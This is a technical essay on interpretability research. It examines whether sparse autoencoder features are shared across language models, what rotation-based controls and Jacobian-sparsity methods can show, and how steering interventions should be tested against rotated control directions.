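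Shared initial weights could explain the match. If all nine SAEs started from the same random directions and training moved them only a little, their dictionaries would match regardless of what the networks had learned. McCann used only 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256) to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues found few strict matches after 5 million tokens, even within one network.

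Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They concluded that another group's successful matches between layers probably depended on this shared seed.

McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs shared their initial weights, but this would be easy to check. If they did, the matching would mostly pair latents with the same index, such as latent 12 with latent 12, and retraining the SAEs from different seeds would lower the match sharply.

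### What the recovered reconstruction shows

The jump from negative explained variance to 0.85 or more doesn't depend on comparing dictionaries, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the toy model, McCann passed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations through the SAE. The SAE reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as for the rotated activations. Because the noise had no features, high explained variance in the toy model is weak evidence about individual features.

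A rotation R could restore much of the score just by aligning the directions in which the two networks' activations vary most. One control is to shuffle the inputs to one network before fitting R, so that the fit pairs unrelated activation vectors. If the score still recovers, the recovery isn't evidence of shared features.

Firing patterns are a better test, because a latent has to respond to the same tokens in both networks. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it does find something the networks have in common. But only 15% to 51% of latents, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. McCann attributes the remaining mismatch to a smaller difference that isn't a rotation. These correlations are too low to conclude that the networks have the same features in rotated form.

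*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives independent support for rotation as a map between networks. It aligned language models trained separately on different languages. After one Procrustes rotation, the correct French counterpart of an English item ranked first 98.1% of the time at the best layer. Matching covariances alone couldn't achieve this, since the test requires finding the right item. A more general linear map or a small neural network didn't improve the result. However, nearest-neighbour retrieval depends only on distances, so it can't identify individual axes.

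A rotation matrix is square, so it can't map between residual streams of different widths. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) instead learned affine maps between models of different sizes and used them to transfer SAEs.

### Whether the rotation is uniformly random

McCann's first evidence for a uniformly random rotation is the distance between R and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99 on Pythia. The expected value is √(2 × 512) = 32. This test is easy to pass because

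‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions. Any orthogonal matrix whose diagonal entries sum to about zero gives the same answer, including one that simply moves every neuron to a new position. McCann ruled out a plain reordering separately. The nearest permutation was still 29.6 away, about as far as it would be from a random rotation.

The second piece of evidence is that the angles of R's eigenvalues were spread around the circle like those of a uniformly random rotation. The test's p-value was about 1, which means only that it found no difference. The Procrustes fit would also return a uniformly random rotation for two unrelated sets of white noise, so a random-looking R isn't evidence that the networks share anything. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post about the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

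The claim also seems to conflict with Adam's tendency to create special coordinates. If every network had a few outlier neurons with the same role, R should map them onto one another instead of scattering them across all 512 axes. Both findings can be roughly right if only a few coordinates are special, because five perfectly matched neurons would reduce the distance to the nearest permutation only from 29.6 to about 29.5 and would barely affect the eigenvalues. Looking for unusually large entries in R, especially in the rows and columns of known outliers, would be a more direct test.

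All of this comes from one author's work on models with at most about 70 million parameters. McCann notes that nobody has tested the account on models with 10 billion parameters or more, and proposes that it would be refuted if a rotation didn't improve the transfer of SAEs between two such models.

### Agreement caused by the method

Features must repeat across runs to be identifiable from the data and the method. But a method can closely recover the true features and still give different results between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two runs scored only 0.77 with each other. The spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature.

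A result can repeat across runs and still be wrong, because every run may share the same bias. For example, the L1 penalty repeatedly led SAEs to learn combinations of colour and shape instead of the separate features.

A more repeatable method may describe the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at a similar sparsity, 81% of a ReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 52% for a Top-K SAE, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Choosing the method with the highest agreement would favour the ReLU SAE, but higher agreement doesn't show that its features are closer to the network's own.

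Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the resulting features could still score highly, but few features were stable across runs. Comparing runs therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not. Using the same initial seed could have hidden this failure, so the SAEs being compared should start from different weights. Also varying the data order, dictionary size and sparsity rule would show whether the agreement between SAEs depends on those choices.

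## Testing whether the network uses the recovered directions

A direction can reappear in every run because it describes the data well, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Suppose two networks differ only after some layer. Their activations at that layer are the same, so any method that uses only those activations, such as ICA or an SAE, cannot distinguish the networks. If their later layers use different directions, the method is wrong about at least one of the networks.

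The Apollo Research blog post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's output, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. It argues that methods that decompose one layer in isolation tend to find features of the activations. For example, all of a network's inputs might lie on a complicated curve in a plane, while the network treats the two coordinates as unrelated. The curve would still show up in the activations, and a researcher could mistake it for something the network had learned.

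### A layer that computes a square

Another example in the post is a layer of ten ReLU neurons trained to compute x² from x. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so it depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and changes along the nine perpendicular directions don't affect it.

The problem can be seen with just three neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with output weights 1, 2 and 2.

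| x | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

For x between 0 and 3, the output stays within 0.25 of x². It depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2). If x is spread evenly over this range, the first direction of principal component analysis (PCA) explains 96% of the variance but lies 37 degrees from (1, 2, 2). The neurons' axes lie 48 to 71 degrees from it. The activations alone can't identify (1, 2, 2), because a network with output weights 1, 0 and 0, which returns x unchanged, would have exactly the same activations.

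In this example, anyone could read the direction from the output weights. Apollo Research therefore extends it to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The functions' ten-dimensional subspaces must overlap, and later layers may depend on only one direction in each. The unused directions would still respond to inputs related to their function, so people could easily find them interpretable.

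### Replies to the argument

Some commenters thought the post's title was too strong, and its writers agreed that they had no conclusive argument. A layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the later layers need from it.

Another commenter argued that a decomposition can be useful even if it differs from the network's own. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", adding up the effects of the two SAE features gives the effect of "red". The authors replied that the same defence would apply to the neurons, which describe the activations without error. The purpose of a decomposition is to work out which combinations the network uses. That answer seems right if the aim is to find the network's own axes, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the network represents colour.

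Several people suggested steering along a direction or deleting it, and checking whether the output changes. A change is some evidence that the network uses that direction, but doing the same to a direction merely close to the true one would also change the output.

Adding activations from more layers doesn't necessarily help. One commenter described a layer that only rotates a plane. If the data lie on a curve before the rotation, they still do afterward, so a method trained on activations from before and after the layer could still report pieces of the curve as features. The method still lacks information about how later layers respond when the activations change.

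### Choosing a rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse

The Jacobian J between two layers contains information about whether the network uses the recovered directions. Its entry J_ij is the change in coordinate i of the later layer per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier one. If Q rotates the earlier layer and R rotates the later one, J becomes RJQᵀ.

Suppose the later layer doubles feature a and copies feature b. When the earlier layer's axes match the features, J has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After a 45-degree rotation of the earlier layer, the entries are 1.41 and 1.41 in the first row and −0.71 and 0.71 in the second, so each coordinate affects both outputs. The sum of the squared entries is still 5, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 3 to 4.24.

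One researcher proposed choosing the axes by inserting a rotation and its inverse into a trained network and searching for the rotation that makes the Jacobian as sparse as possible on average over the inputs. Each rotated coordinate would then affect only a few coordinates downstream.

The search works only if the basis of one of the two layers is already known. If the later layer simply copied both features, J would be the identity matrix, and applying any rotation Q to both layers would leave J unchanged. The proposal is therefore to start from the input pixels, assume that they are already good axes, and work forward one layer at a time. The search could also start from the outputs and work backward.

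In a preliminary test on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the middle layer's Jacobian became much sparser, while those of the first and last layers hardly improved. A single rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse for many inputs would be better evidence than one that does so for a single input, because singular value decomposition can make any one matrix diagonal by rotating both sides. Another check is to choose a layer's axes twice, once from its connections to the layer before and once from its connections to the layer after. If the network uses these axes, the two sets should mostly match. The proposer doubted that they would, and expected the method to be useful rather than fundamental.

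The main objection was that superposition leaves no rotation with one feature per axis. If two unrelated features each occur on 5% of inputs, they occur together on only 0.25%, so a network loses little by letting them share a neuron. The proposer had expected well-trained networks to avoid superposition but came to accept the argument, while still hoping a rotation could make the Jacobian sparser.

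### What happened in larger tests

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar idea further. They whitened each layer's activations, stacked the Jacobians for many inputs into one matrix, and used its right singular vectors as the new axes. In the squaring example, every input has the same gradient, (1, 2, 2), so the method would find that direction and discard the other two.

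This amounts to PCA on the gradients without centring, so it has some of PCA's limits. If several directions have equal singular values, the method doesn't determine a unique basis for the space they span, and a singular vector can mix several features. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they haven't proved that their axes always give the sparsest interactions.

The method worked fairly well on small image classifiers. It needed fewer connections between layers than PCA did to preserve accuracy, in every layer of all five networks. It also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along that direction to its average for the image's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the later layers use it. On GPT-2 Small, however, the new axes were no more interpretable than PCA's, and their interactions were only slightly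 sparser in some layers. The researchers suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, but their method assumes they don't.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped that assumption. They trained one SAE on the input of a transformer's feedforward step and another on its output, with the loss

reconstruction errors + (λ/k²) × (sum of |J_ij|),

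where J now connects the latents of the two SAEs and k is the number of latents active at once. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. Only active latents count, however, so with k = 32 there are just 1,024 entries to compute.

The Jacobians became far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and interpretability scores were similar. The loss rewards sparsity, so sparsity alone isn't strong evidence. A control provides better evidence. Jacobians were substantially sparser in trained transformers than in transformers with re-initialised weights, and the new penalty made more difference in the trained ones, so part of the sparsity comes from something the network learned.

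A Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tried large ones. They subtracted 1 from an input latent, typically 2.5, and found that the Jacobian predicted the size of the output latent's change almost exactly for 97.7% of latent pairs. The method covers one feedforward step at a time, so it can't show whether the rest of the network uses the same latents.

### Features that look separate but change several concepts

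To test SAE features by intervention, researchers need to know which concepts should change and which should stay the same. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar that labelled each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, with activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. In some training sets they correlated positive sentiment with the science domain, with correlations up to 1, but they kept the two uncorrelated in the test set.

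The first test measured how well single features matched the concepts. Probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the labels, did best until the correlation reached about 0.9. The SAEs did worse but, unlike the models' own neurons, scored highly on disentanglement, meaning that most features were informative about only one concept. The SAEs were weak on completeness, since it generally took about ten features to recover one concept fully.

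These scores suggest that changing one feature should leave the other concepts alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined a feature's selectivity as

|change in the intended concept value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|.

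The scores below come from the SAEs trained with a correlation of 0.1. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of activation vectors.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, average (best feature) | Gemma 2 2B, average (best feature) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. This sum covers seven to nine concept values, so a typical unintended change is a little under half the size of the intended one. The separation is still far weaker than the disentanglement scores suggested.

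Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the features barely interacted. Additive effects are compatible with low selectivity. As with the name features in the word problems, a steering vector shifts each later reading by a dot product, so the effects of two vectors add up whatever their angles. But a vector leaves a concept's reading unchanged only if it is perpendicular to the direction used to read that concept.

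For the same reason, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the directions for reading two concepts are 60 degrees apart. A unit step along the first direction changes the second reading by 0.5. A unit step that changes only the first reading has to be perpendicular to the second direction, and it changes the first reading by 0.87. Mueller and colleagues also chose features by their estimated effect on the output instead of their correlation with the concept, which made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

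The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, and five times a feature's maximum activation is far outside its normal range. The experiment compared types of autoencoder. It didn't compare recovered directions with rotated ones, so it doesn't show whether other axes in the same space would have been more or less selective.

### Intervening with a rotated control

Adding rotated directions turns steering into a test of the axes, much as rotating the neurons did for interpretability scores.

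1. Choose a group of k recovered directions, such as SAE features that often fire together. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace.
2. Add one of the directions, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations for inputs that played no part in finding it.
3. Measure the change in the intended concept, the changes in other labelled concepts, and the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.
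4. Draw a random k-by-k rotation R and multiply every recovered direction by I − UUᵀ + URUᵀ. This rotates the directions within their subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat step 4 with many rotations, and compare both the intended and the unintended effects with those of the original directions.

The unintended effects of steering matter most. Suppose later layers read two concepts along perpendicular axes, and we steer along a direction slightly off the first axis.

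| Angle from the first axis | Change in the first concept | Change in the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| 5 degrees | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 15 degrees | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An error of 15 degrees reduces the intended effect by only 3%, but it also produces an unintended effect more than a quarter as large as the intended one. If the rotated directions are just as selective as the recovered ones, later layers may well use the subspace, but the test gives no reason to prefer the recovered axes within it.

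*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a good example of most of this procedure. It steered four chat models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. Each direction was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Over 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Three kinds of control had almost no effect: random directions of the same length, directions made from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random directions scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions did.

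Raj chose the steering strengths to protect scores on three standard benchmarks. At the middle of three tolerance levels, perplexity on other text still rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about 10 points, although this drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The angle between two behaviours' directions was a poor predictor of side effects, since their cosine similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with how much steering one behaviour changed the other.

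#### Why the control should come from the same subspace

Raj drew random directions from the whole residual stream, so outperforming them doesn't show that the exact angle matters. The same is true of outperforming rotated neurons in a wide layer. A stricter control would rotate the seven behaviours' directions within the subspace they span. A random direction in that subspace typically has a cosine of about 0.38 with each of them, compared with about 0.016 in the full 4,096 dimensions.

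Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that shuffling labels can produce control directions close to the original. In 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B, 25.3% of the directions built from the same examples with randomly flipped signs had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Every one that exceeded the original's average effect had a cosine above 0.80. Rotated directions in a small subspace will sometimes be close to the original too, so researchers should report each control's cosine with the original beside its effect.

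#### Directions with the same effect

Even a selective direction v may not be the only one that produces its effect. If J is the Jacobian from the layer to the output and Jn = 0 for some vector n, then steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v, to first order. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested this by adding random perpendicular unit vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. The average difference in effect was 0.12 standard deviations for a Llama model and 0.13 for a Qwen model, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

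The strength of this evidence depends on the length of v. Adding a unit vector to a steering vector ten times as long rotates the steering vector by less than 6 degrees, and a rotation that small would make little difference even if every direction mattered.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in the Llama model, the vectors were 123 degrees apart, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors can also have similar effects because neither does much, so the comparison should include the unsteered model's score.
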